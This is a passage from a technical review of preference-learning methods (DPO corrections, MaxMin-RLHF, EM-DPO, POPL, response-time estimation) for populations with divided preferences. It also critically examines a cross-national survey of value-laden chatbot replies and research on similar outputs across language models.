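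Linked answers can also improve DPO when the developer wants one model for everybody. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, aim for the highest average reward across types of user. They prove that the earlier limit on ranking responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons also applies to noisy choices. DPO treats the population's average choice probability as though it came from one person with the average reward gap. The resulting error depends on how much the gap varies between people. Two answers per person reveal that variation, and Shirali and colleagues use it to correct the predicted probability:

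$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

Here h is the average reward gap implied by the language model, σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function and V is the estimated variance of the gap. To estimate V, they train a network on linked answers to predict how often one person would choose the same response twice.

The correction can change which reply ranks first. In the earlier example, 60% of people favoured A by 5 units and 40% favoured B by 10, so B led by 1 on average, but ordinary DPO gives A a lead of about 0.4. We calculate that, with unlimited data, the corrected formula gives B a lead of about 1.2, which is slightly too large but puts the replies in the right order.

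### When every group labels every pair

One might expect the problem to disappear if the developer knew each annotator's type and had someone of every type label every pair. Shirali and colleagues find that it doesn't quite. For two equally common types with reward gaps g₁ and g₂ in favour of A,

$$\frac{P(\text{both choose } A)}{P(\text{both choose } B)} = e^{\,g_1 + g_2}$$

The pairs on which both types agree therefore reveal the sum of the gaps, which is enough to calculate the average. A slightly modified version of DPO, trained only on unanimous labels, finds the best policy if there are enough of them.

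But it discards every disagreement. If one type favours A by 5 and the other favours B by 10, they agree only 0.7% of the time, so it discards more than 99% of the labels. If each type always chose the response it favoured, they would never agree and there would be nothing to train on. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, direct methods like DPO cannot avoid this. These methods use a loss that depends on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained and original models give them, and any such loss that always finds the best policy with enough data must ignore all disagreements.

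They tested the unanimity method by training Llama-3-8B on labels from three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. With this method, the DPO model's ranking of responses matched the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. A similar change to reward modelling raised the match from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, they redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison leaves out the effect of discarding data. For practical use, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores, relabelling the data with the average and then running ordinary DPO. This approach uses all the comparisons.

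### How long people take to choose

A person with a strong preference usually decides faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover the average preference from a single anonymous choice per person.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain both what people choose and how quickly. Evidence accumulates as a random walk with a steady drift v, the difference in utility between the two options. The person decides when the total reaches a boundary, +b for the first option or −b for the second. If we ignore response times, the probability of choosing the first option is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry model again.

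If the boundary is known, an unbiased estimate of the average utility difference is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_b(t_i)$$

where zᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the choice and w_b(tᵢ) is a weight based on the response time. For a quick decision the weight is roughly b divided by the time taken, just as speed is distance over time, and for a slow one it is close to zero. Someone who favours B by 10 units decides in about half the time that someone who favours A by 5 needs. The estimate uses this difference, which the choices alone hardly show. The developer doesn't have to know b either, since the frequency of very fast answers reveals it.

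The best earlier guarantee for a single comparison per person allowed the learned policy to fall short of the optimum by a factor of about 2.3. Echenique and colleagues prove that using response times eliminates this loss, given unlimited data and utilities that are linear in known features.

In their test with real people, 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of the participants' individually fitted preferences, using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The response-time method reached about 0.998, while Bradley-Terry on the choices alone levelled off between 0.993 and 0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, and the task was much simpler than judging two long replies about bereavement.

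In such a task, annotators would spend much of their time reading. The theory can allow for time that isn't spent deciding, but annotators also differ in reading speed and caution, and the main result assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If devout annotators were simply more careful, their slower answers would look like weaker preferences. Standard preference datasets also don't record response times. The method doesn't find groups either, because it estimates only the average, which may describe nobody in a divided population.

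### Mixtures of reward models

A developer can find the groups by fitting several reward models at once and using the data to work out which annotators belong to which model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) combines this method with a rule for training one language model that no group finds too bad.

They begin by proving that a single reward model must fail somebody. For each group u, they measure how much worse the shared model does, by that group's own reward, than a model trained for the group alone. This gap is at least

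$$\frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

where η_u is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The constants λ, L and D depend on the features and the language model. For two groups of 80% and 20%, the bound is four times as high for the smaller group. It also quadruples when β is halved.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. If two groups want different replies, no single model, including one trained by their own method, can match both of the models trained separately for each group. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer one shared model over another. The bound drops to zero if some combination of features never varies in the data, because λ is then zero.

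Their method first finds the groups by expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with hidden categories, and then trains the language model:

1. Choose the number of groups, K, and start with K different reward models.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model under which their recorded choices are most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the groups settle.
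4. Train one language model to make the lowest of the K groups' average rewards as high as possible, with the usual KL penalty.

The assignment step depends on having several choices from each person. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and an annotator has picked the more religious reply three times. If the first group's reward model gives each of these choices a 70% chance and the second group's gives it 30%, she belongs to the first group with probability 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or 93%. After one choice, the probability would be 70%. MaxMin-RLHF assigns her to the first group outright, whereas Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which gives her choices 93% weight when training the first group's model and 7% when training the second's. EM-DPO trains a language model for each group directly, without reward models.

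In a demonstration with film reviews, Chakraborty and colleagues created a majority that wanted positive text of any length and a minority that wanted short text of any tone. GPT-2 trained on a single reward wrote very positive text but didn't keep it short. They report that MaxMin-RLHF outperformed existing methods on GPT-2 and on Tulu2-7B, a larger open model. But a short, positive review would have satisfied both groups, so the demonstration shows a minority's preference being overlooked more than it shows two groups in conflict.

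### Who is worst off?

When preferences do conflict, the worst-off rule can give a very different result from averaging. Suppose secular users value the secular reply at 1, the mixed reply at 0.6 and the religious reply at 0, and devout users value them the other way round. Ignoring the KL penalty, maximising the lowest reward means always giving the mixed reply, whatever the groups' sizes, because it guarantees both groups 0.6, while alternating between the other two guarantees only 0.5. Averaging would switch to the secular reply once more than 60% of people were secular. Disregarding size protects a small minority, but it equally protects a cluster of careless or malicious annotators.

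A more technical objection is that comparisons don't show which group is worst off. Adding 10 to one group's reward for every reply changes none of its choices, but the other group will then nearly always have the lowest reward. Shirali and colleagues generalise this. Suppose a rule combines the groups' rewards for each reply into one score, and its ranking of replies must not depend on such shifts. Under weak conditions, the rule must be a weighted sum, which rules out taking the minimum. A developer can fix the zero point by convention, for example by giving the original model's replies an average reward of zero in every group, but that convention then partly determines which group counts as worst off.

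Chidambaram and colleagues choose a shared model that minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses by using the shared model instead of its own best model. Adding 10 to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its regret, so it doesn't matter where each group's rewards have their zero. The scale still matters, since a group with larger reward differences can have a larger regret.

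They tried this on annotators simulated from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 answers each. Among the groups EM found, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 under ordinary DPO. Training separate models for these groups improved predictions of individual choices much less. The best of these models predicted 71% of choices for Britain, the smallest group, and 77% for Pakistan, compared with 68% and 75% for ordinary DPO. They did slightly worse than ordinary DPO for Indonesia and Mexico. Even models trained with the true country labels reached only 70% to 78%. Each simulated answer was a random draw from a country's poll results, so knowing the country could explain only part of the disagreement.

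### Looking for groups without assigning anyone

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents POPL, a method that does not require the number of groups or a record of who made each choice. POPL treats every comparison as a separate test, which a candidate model passes if it ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. When people's preferences conflict, no model can pass every test, so POPL keeps a collection of models that pass different combinations of tests.

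POPL starts with many random models and puts the comparisons in a random order. It keeps only the models that pass the first comparison, then only those that also pass the second, and so on until one is left or the comparisons run out. If no remaining model passes a comparison, POPL skips it. The selected model goes into the next collection of models, and POPL repeats the process with new random orders to select more. It then makes small random changes to the selected models and starts again. Because early comparisons count most, an order that begins with devout users' choices tends to select a model that suits those users.

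Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that each group's best model is Pareto-optimal, which roughly means that no other model passes all the same tests and more. The proof assumes that annotators never make mistakes, and it doesn't show that every Pareto-optimal model belongs to a real group. In the divided population from the start of this section, the pool contains equal numbers of A over B, B over A, B over C and C over B. Like other methods, POPL is limited by the anonymity of these pairs. It can combine A over B from a secular annotator with C over B from a devout one, producing a ranking that nobody holds. By symmetry, all six rankings are equally likely to win, and four of them match nobody's preferences.

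The surplus models may do little harm if the developer can later ask a user for a few choices and select the model that best fits those choices. This is one of two uses Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues intend for the models; the other is checking whether a policy is fair to all groups. The collection also captures information that the spread of scores proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues leaves out. A wide spread for both the secular and the religious reply shows that people disagree about each, but not that those who like one dislike the other. Each POPL model scores both replies from one point of view, so the collection can show this link.

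Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report that their method outperformed the baselines on a simple artificial problem, a grid world, simulated robots and a language-model task that mixed preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. None of these tests involved cultural or political groups.

### What the developer must supply

The methods replace the missing group labels with different kinds of information:

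| Method | Needed from annotators | The developer must know or assume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way choices (theory) | One choice among three each | The relevant features, and candidates that don't depend on the person | The distribution of preferences |
| EM-DPO | Several linked choices each, or one three-way choice | The number of groups | A model for each group |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Several linked choices each | The number of groups, and a common zero for their rewards | A reward model for each group and one shared language model |
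| Corrected DPO | Two linked choices each | How choices depend on rewards | One model that approximately maximises average reward |
| Unanimity loss | A label from every type for every pair | Each annotator's type | One model that maximises average reward |
| Response times | One timed choice each | A drift-diffusion process with a shared boundary | The average preference |
| POPL | Anonymous comparisons | Nothing about groups, but no annotator errors if the proof is to hold | Many models, some of which may fit no group |

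The number of groups, K, is hard to know in advance. If K is too small, a minority may share a cluster with the majority it most resembles. If K is too large, some clusters may reflect only chance. Chidambaram and colleagues treat K as a setting to tune. Statisticians can also estimate K along with the groups, as *Modeling Preferences* (2023) does for reviewers' rankings and ratings.

Even with the right number of groups, EM may not find the cultural or political groups a developer is interested in. It fits whatever division best explains the choices, and the most common source of disagreement in the datasets examined by *Diverging Preferences* was verbosity. With K set to two, EM might well separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones, leaving devout and secular annotators mixed in both clusters. Clusters found in real data can also improve predictions only slightly.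 Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, split 21 annotators of text summaries into two clusters. The separate reward models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, against 52.1% for one shared model.

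## Survey evidence: how people's choices differ along two dimensions of values

The proofs about pooled data assume a population whose preferences conflict. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries to find out whether chatbot users disagree that much about ordinary requests. They used two dimensions of values from political science to decide which differences to look for.

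### Two dimensions from several hundred questions

The World Values Survey is a questionnaire that a network of social scientists has put to representative national samples since 1981. The survey covers almost 100 countries with close to 90% of the world's population, according to the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network. *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to choosing among the survey's variables, notes that there are several hundred.

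The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed these answers using factor analysis, a method for identifying answers that tend to occur together. Suppose that in countries where many people call God important in their lives, many are also proud of their nation and few think abortion is ever justified. A single underlying variable can then summarise all three answers. Inglehart and Welzel report that two such variables account for more than 70% of the differences between countries on ten survey questions.

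The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasise religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. People with secular-rational values give these less weight and tend to be more accepting of social change and individual choice. The second dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. People with survival values put economic and physical security first, and tend to be relatively ethnocentric and low in trust and tolerance. People with self-expression values favour environmental protection, acceptance of foreigners, equality for women and gay people, and a say in political and economic decisions. Inglehart had argued since the 1970s that people who grow up in prosperity move towards self-expression values because they take material security for granted.

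Zhang and colleagues chose these dimensions partly because they correlate with common political divides. This is plausible, since the axes are built on questions about God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride. But neither axis is simply a left-right divide. Survival values, for example, combine concern for economic security, which left-wing parties often champion, with a wariness of foreigners that is more common on the right. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how participants' choices relate to their politics, so the survey is evidence about values and only indirectly about political groups.

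The 70% figure refers to differences between countries, and people within one country could differ mainly in other ways. For example, religious countries may tend to be more patriotic even if devout people within each country are no prouder of their nation than anyone else.

### Do the dimensions mean the same thing in every country?

Comparing countries on an axis assumes that the questions work in the same way in all of them. In the usual statistical model, a person in country c whose position on the axis is η answers question i with

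$$x_i = \tau_{ic} + \lambda_{ic}\,\eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here λ is how strongly the answer depends on the value, τ is the typical answer of someone whose position on that value is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. Measurement invariance means that λ and τ are the same in every country. Without it, a difference in average answers may not reflect a difference in values. Suppose one question asks whether people have signed a petition, and signing is dangerous in one of the countries. People there will sign less often than people elsewhere who value self-expression equally, so the country will look more survival-minded than it is.

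Tests have not supported this assumption. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, names Alemán and Woods as two of the few researchers who had tested the self-expression index across countries. When he and Hermann Dülmer tried something similar, the questions functioned so differently across countries that their models did not converge. Sokolov examined a successor index, which measures what Welzel calls emancipative values. In *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018), he reports that its scale is not comparable across countries or cultural zones and that it mixes several value dimensions.

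Welzel has defended the measures on two grounds. The first is that such tests apply the wrong standard. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), he and Inglehart argue that researchers should judge a measure mainly by its links to other things it ought to predict, rather than by how consistently the answers to its questions correlate. Welzel repeated the point in a reply that Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), complaining that scholars discard measures with strong and meaningful links to the expected outcomes. This defence is weaker if Sokolov is right about the mixing, because one component can be the reason an index predicts how democratic a country is, while the others measure something else.

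Welzel's second defence, made with Brunkert and colleagues in *Non-invariance?* (2023), is that much of the apparent inconsistency arises because survey scales have a top and a bottom. If half of a country's people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the variance of their answers is 0.25. If 95% answer yes, the variance is below 0.05, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything else. The question then seems to work differently in that country, even though everyone understood it the same way.

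In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. They also reject the comparison of a values index to a price index, which combines items that need not be correlated. They write that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical reason for treating values this way and ignores the difficulty of validating such an index. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert respond in *Against the Mainstream* (2023) with a mathematical proof that gaps between group averages on closed scales alone produce inconsistency.

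Such a proof identifies a possible cause of a failed test, but people in different countries may also have understood a question differently. For chatbot preferences, the dispute matters most in comparisons between countries. Concluding that Americans and Indians want the same things requires an assumption such as that a traditional reply means the same in Hindi as in English. No such assumption is needed to find out whether Americans disagree with each other.

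### The survey

Zhang and colleagues began with an exploratory study of about 200 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They had picked four candidate dimensions from earlier research: the two of Inglehart and Welzel, individualism versus collectivism, and views on gender roles and the family. Participants judged replies to ten chatbot prompts, could describe a better reply if none suited them, and wrote their own ideal replies to four more prompts. When the researchers sorted the written replies by the values in them, the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions most clearly separated people's preferences. The samples were small and unrepresentative, but this was the only stage at which participants could ask for something they had not been offered.

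For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country, matched to the national population by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. The researchers wrote 60 prompts that resemble everyday chatbot use, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "What are some productivity hacks?". Each participant saw 20 randomly chosen prompts and picked one of four short replies to each.

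Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote all the replies. The default reply came from a plain request for a short answer. For the other three, the researchers asked the model for four answers reflecting different perspectives on one dimension of values, then kept three and labelled each as representing one pole or as balanced. For 42 of the 60 prompts (70%), this was one of the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. Professionals translated the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, leaving out a few prompts that made little sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Half of the Indian participants chose to read in English.

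Some of the contrasts closely match the definitions. When a user asks for help talking to their mother, the traditional reply recommends respect and deference because a parent deserves "obedience and gratitude", while the secular-rational reply treats the conversation as a problem for both to analyse. Other contrasts match the definitions only loosely. For a social media post about a holiday in Argentina, the survival reply is a cheerful summary of glaciers and wine, and the self-expression reply is a more effusive account of the same trip. Someone who picks the first may just dislike gushing prose, which has nothing to do with economic security or distrust of foreigners. In a story about talking trees, the trees save water before a drought in the survival version, and a willow wants to be a poet in the self-expression version. The replies to "What capabilities do you have?" include two secular-rational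 ones and no traditional one.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged replies on things other than the labelled values. Choosing a reply with a certain label is therefore weaker evidence that a person holds the corresponding value than their answer to a question about God or abortion.

### A wide spread within countries and little difference between them

Zhang and colleagues scored each choice of a secular-rational or self-expression reply as 1, a balanced reply as 0.5 and a traditional or survival reply as 0. A participant's score on each dimension was the average over that dimension's prompts. In every country, the distribution of scores had a single peak near 0.5, and a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of traditional or secular-rational values with survival or self-expression values.

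The five distributions looked much alike. This is surprising, since Inglehart and Welzel derived the dimensions because they separate countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts explain the similarity. World Values Survey questions cover God, abortion and national pride, whereas their participants chose between travel posts and productivity tips.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't add political or religious prompts to the survey to test it. If it is correct, it also limits the finding, because similar choices about wedding speeches don't imply that Brazilians and Italians want similar answers to a question about abortion, where a developer would most expect cultural conflict. The way the researchers treated the default reply may also have obscured differences between countries.

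### The reply people chose most

Participants picked the default reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Choosing at random among the four replies would have given 25%.

These are the largest differences between countries in the survey, and chance can't explain them. Even if each American had made the same kind of choice 20 times, leaving only 3,000 independent observations from 3,000 people, the standard error of the 61% would be under one percentage point.

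The main analysis leaves these choices out because the default reply was usually secular-rational or self-expressive. Participants therefore often had two replies to choose from on one side and only one on the other, which would have skewed the scores. When Zhang and colleagues did include the default, scores shifted towards self-expression in all five countries, although many people still scored on the survival side. Scores on the other dimension remained balanced.

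Leaving out the default also creates a bias, however. Suppose a participant prefers a secular-rational reply on eight prompts and a traditional one on four. On four of the eight, she picks the default because she finds it the better of the two secular replies. After the researchers drop those choices, four of each kind remain, so her score is 0.5, which suggests no leaning even though she prefers secular replies two to one. The bias is greater where the default is more popular, so it affects Americans more than Indians and could make the two countries look more alike than they are.

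Including the default can just as easily exaggerate differences. If it always counted as a self-expression reply and everyone's remaining choices averaged 0.5, the American average would be about 0.81 and the Indian average about 0.68. This gap might have nothing to do with values. The model wrote the default when asked for a good short answer, but wrote the other replies when told to display a perspective, which can make an answer preachy or contrived. Americans may also have liked the default more because they read it in the original English. Comparing Indians who read English with those who read Hindi would give a first indication of whether language mattered, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

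The default may be popular because many people are already content with the values in a typical model's answers, or because they prefer an answer that wasn't written to make a point. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because the default differs from the other replies in both its values and how it was produced. A fairer test would compare two replies of matched quality, one from each pole.

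### How much of the spread could be noise?

Each score is based on very few choices. A participant who saw 20 prompts saw about 14 that concerned the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, or roughly seven per dimension if they were split evenly. Removing the default choices leaves even fewer.

Random choice among the three remaining replies would also produce a spread of scores. A single choice that is equally likely to score 0, 0.5 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(1/6), or about 0.41, and an average over n choices has a standard deviation of 0.41/√n. With seven choices this is 0.15. If the default was equally popular on every kind of prompt, the figures for each country are roughly these:

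| Country | Default chosen | Choices left per dimension | Standard deviation from random choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Italy | 53% | 3.3 | 0.23 |
| France | 51% | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| Brazil | 45% | 3.9 | 0.21 |
| India | 35% | 4.6 | 0.19 |

The true figures would be slightly higher, because some participants had fewer choices left than the average and their scores would vary more.

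That is a lot of spread on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone has three choices left on a dimension and makes each one at random, there are 27 equally likely sequences of choices. Ten give a score below 0.5, seven give exactly 0.5 and ten give a score above it. About 15% of such people would score 1/6 or less and look firmly traditional, and another 15% would look firmly secular-rational. With three random choices on the other dimension too, each of the four quadrants would contain about 14% of the population. So even if nobody had any preference about values, the scores would form a hump centred on 0.5, with a substantial share of people in every quadrant.

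The default was too popular for participants to have been picking at random among all four replies. But when they rejected the default, they may have chosen among the others by length, tone or wit. If those qualities were unrelated to the labels, the scores would scatter just as they do under random choice. People with identical tastes would also get different scores, because each saw a different selection of prompts.

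Real differences in values would add to this spread. In the simplest case, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of people's true leanings plus the variance due to noise. If the American scores had a standard deviation of 0.30 (an invented figure), their variance would be 0.09. Noise would account for about 0.06 of that, and lasting differences between people would account for only the remaining third. The calculation is rough because people with firm preferences choose more consistently than a die and so produce less noise.

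The usual check is reliability, the extent to which people who lean one way on some prompts lean the same way on others. Researchers can estimate it by splitting each participant's prompts into two halves and correlating the two scores. Zhang and colleagues do not report reliability for the survey, an omission that matters because their data are well suited to estimating it. A few choices are too few to measure one person's leaning well, but 3,000 people per country are more than enough to estimate how consistent people are on average. The theory of hidden groups requires either choices among three or more options or several choices from the same person, and this survey has both.

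If most of the spread is noise, the scores should vary most in the United States, where participants had the fewest choices left, and least in India.

Noise matters much less when comparing countries. Averaging over 3,000 people shrinks random variation of 0.25 to less than 0.005, so even small differences between national averages would be visible. Random error therefore makes the similarity between countries less uncertain than the diversity within them, though the missing default choices could still have distorted the finding of similarity. Noise also affects Zhang and colleagues' comparison of each participant's average with the averages of 21 language models.

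### Judging replies to someone else's question

Participants read answers to prompts they hadn't written. An advantage of assigning the prompts at random from one pool is that devout and secular participants didn't see different replies just because they had asked different questions.

But people may not want for a stranger what they want for themselves, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people might apply different criteria to their own prompts. Suppose a devout participant reads that somebody is struggling with a loss. She might pick the secular reply because she doesn't know whether this person believes in God, even though she would want a religious reply in her own grief. The survey would then understate her preference for religious replies. It could also overstate preferences, since seeing four replies side by side draws attention to differences that a user who receives only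 one would not notice.

The scores also don't measure how strongly people hold their preferences, and comparison data usually don't either. A mild preference for a less effusive travel post therefore counts as much as a strong preference for advice that respects a parent's authority.

The survey does show that no single reply satisfied nearly everyone. Even in the United States, participants chose one of the three replies written to express a perspective 39% of the time, and in India they did so 65% of the time. Some of these choices surely reflect values, as the replies people wrote in the exploratory study suggest, but the share is unknown. Participants could make these choices only because the researchers had instructed a model to write towards particular values, which developers don't ordinarily do when they collect preferences.

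## Observed model behaviour: the range of values in the responses people are offered

When a model is given no instructions about values, the responses annotators see express only its default values. Zhang and colleagues measured these defaults by giving the survey's prompts to 21 models, including commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and open models such as Llama.

### Where the models' answers fall

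Each model answered every prompt 20 times at a temperature of one. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced reply that participants had seen, judging which was more secular-rational and which was more self-expressive. On the first dimension, an answer scored 1 if it was more secular-rational than the balanced reply, 0 if it was more traditional, and 0.5 for a tie. The second dimension was scored the same way, with 1 for self-expression and 0 for survival. Averaging over the prompts gave each model one score per dimension for each of its 20 runs.

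In English, almost all of the 21 models' scores were in the quarter of the map that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues call this an "algorithmic monoculture", meaning that many separately developed models produce the same outcome.

The judge compared each pair of responses twice, once in each order. On replies the researchers had labelled by hand, it was right 80–84% of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 88–91% for survival versus self-expression, depending on the language. Random errors would pull scores towards 0.5, so they can't explain why the models cluster away from it. A consistent bias in the judge could explain it, and an overall accuracy figure isn't enough to rule that out. The labelled replies were also only two or three sentences long, whereas models answering freely often write several paragraphs, with more room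 to mention inclusivity or personal choice.

The scoring makes models look further from the centre than people with similar tastes. A participant who always picks the balanced reply scores 0.5, while a model whose answers are always very slightly more secular than that reply scores 1, the same as a model whose answers are always militantly secular. A high score therefore means that most of a model's answers are more secular than the balanced reply, but they may be only slightly so.

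Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people vary much more than models, but models' scores would vary less even if everyone chose at random, because each score averages more choices. A model's score on each dimension averages about 21 prompts, if the 42 relevant prompts were evenly split, while an American participant's averages about three choices. With random choice, the standard deviation would be about 0.09 for the models' scores and about 0.25 for the Americans'. But random choice would also centre the models' scores on 0.5, so it doesn't explain why the models all lean the same way.

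### How the 41% was computed

The best-known result of this evaluation is that the models' English responses align with only 41% of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues calculated this figure by taking the lowest secular-rational score and the lowest self-expression score among the models, then counting the people whose scores were at or above both.

This rule is generous in one respect, because it counts people as represented even if they are more secular or self-expressive than every model. The minimums also depend entirely on the most extreme results. Adding one unusual model to the 21 could raise the figure, even if hardly anyone used that model, but could never lower it.

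The figure can also change sharply if a minimum moves slightly, because so many people score exactly 0.5. If people had three choices left on each dimension and made them all at random, about 40% would score at least 0.5 on both dimensions, but only 14% would score above 0.5 on both. A population with no preferences about values would therefore produce nearly the reported figure if the models' minimums were both exactly 0.5, and about a third of that if the minimums were slightly higher.

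Finally, the human scores exclude every choice of the default reply, the most popular option in the American survey. Because that reply was ordinary model output, the 41% figure does not show that such output fails to satisfy the other 59% of people. The evidence that all the models lean the same way is much stronger than this estimate of how many people they leave out.

### What four draws contain

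Zhang and colleagues also looked at sets of four responses drawn independently at a temperature of one, as an annotator might see them. On average across models, 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival response.

Different patterns could produce these averages. If a traditional response were equally likely on every prompt, its chance would be about 4% per draw. Showing annotators more candidates would then help, since 20 draws would include at least one traditional response 56% of the time. But a model that always answered traditionally on 15% of prompts and never on the rest would produce the same average, and more draws would not yield a traditional response on those other prompts. Drawing from several models helps only if they give traditional responses on different prompts.

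Zhang and colleagues print sets of candidate responses to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" that show how narrow the choice can be. All four of GPT-4o's responses begin "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind or what they are putting off. Every response from Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mixtral and Qwen also agrees to chat. Someone who thinks a good assistant should send her back to work can only choose between warmer and cooler ways of agreeing to chat.

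Classification errors probably don't explain the low coverage. If GPT-4o had independently misclassified one in five secular responses as traditional, 59% of sets would have appeared to contain a traditional response even if none did. The measured average was 15%, so such errors must have been much rarer, unless GPT-4o repeated the same error on several near-identical responses. It may also have missed some traditional responses, in which case coverage was higher than measured.

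### Why a higher temperature doesn't solve this

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A token with probability p at a temperature of one has a probability proportional to p^(1/T) at temperature T. Raising T above one shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, regardless of what the tokens mean.

Suppose a reply to the grieving user can open in 22 ways, and the opening determines whether the reply is religious. In this invented example, one secular opening has a probability of 58%, and the other 20 secular openings and the only religious one have 2% each. At T = 1.5, the most common opening falls to 31%, so the replies sound much more varied. But most of the probability it loses goes to the other secular openings, and the religious one rises only to 3.3%. The chance that a set of four replies includes a religious one increases from about 8% to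 12.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled at lower temperatures, including zero, and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values covered. At zero, a model gives the same response every time, so coverage depends only on how often its most probable response is traditional. Higher temperatures can also produce strings of unrelated words, as Slocum and colleagues found with DPO at a temperature of 1.4.

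### Other languages

The pattern is weaker outside English. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models' scores mostly stayed in the same quarter of the map but were more spread out. In Hindi, some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a request for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. In English, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about democratised knowledge, civic engagement and inclusivity. In Hindi, it listed free access, neutrality, accuracy and saved time. The difference may reflect values, but the Hindi answer is also simpler and more repetitive, as one might expect from a small model writing in a language it handles less well. A judge could easily mistake plain, practical writing for an expression of survival values. GPT-4o judged Hindi about as accurately as English, but the researchers tested it on professional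 translations, so the test wouldn't reveal this mistake.

If the shift is real, Hindi-speaking annotators see a different range of values from English-speaking ones, though nobody planned it that way. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the shift to get more varied candidates, by generating responses in one language and translating them into another, but they didn't test this.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

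Other researchers have found that models resemble one another in ways unrelated to the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real user queries with no single right answer. They report that individual models repeatedly give similar responses, and that responses from different models are also strikingly similar. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and most compared it to a river.

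Jiang and colleagues measured similarity by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. A score of 1 is a perfect match. For 79% of queries, responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses to unrelated queries typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is too easy a test, because any two sensible answers to one question resemble each other more than answers to different questions. Among pairs of answers that addressed the same prompt but expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs of answers to the same prompt. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested. The paper also points out that nobody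 had measured how varied human answers would be, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the time test on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the responses used the river. Across twelve topics, prompts that asked for something unexpected reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

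This work supports the claim that separately developed models converge, but it isn't evidence about values. Knowing that models often produce river metaphors doesn't help predict whether a model would comfort someone with religion. Zhang and colleagues measured values directly and had human data for comparison, although their participants chose among replies instead of writing their own. Jiang and colleagues' finding about judging is more relevant to conflicting preferences. They had 25 people rate each response and found that reward models and judge models matched human ratings less well where people's preferences diverged.

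*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models meet the Overton aim of presenting the whole range of reasonable views. It surveyed a representative sample of 1,208 Americans about eight models' answers to 60 questions. On a scale where 1 means that the answers cover every viewpoint, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. (The similarity to Zhang and colleagues' 41% is a coincidence, since that figure concerns people rather than viewpoints.) The low scores don't imply that all the models favour the same view, but they do mean that single answers seldom make up for narrow sets of candidate responses by including several perspectives.

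### Asking a model about its values

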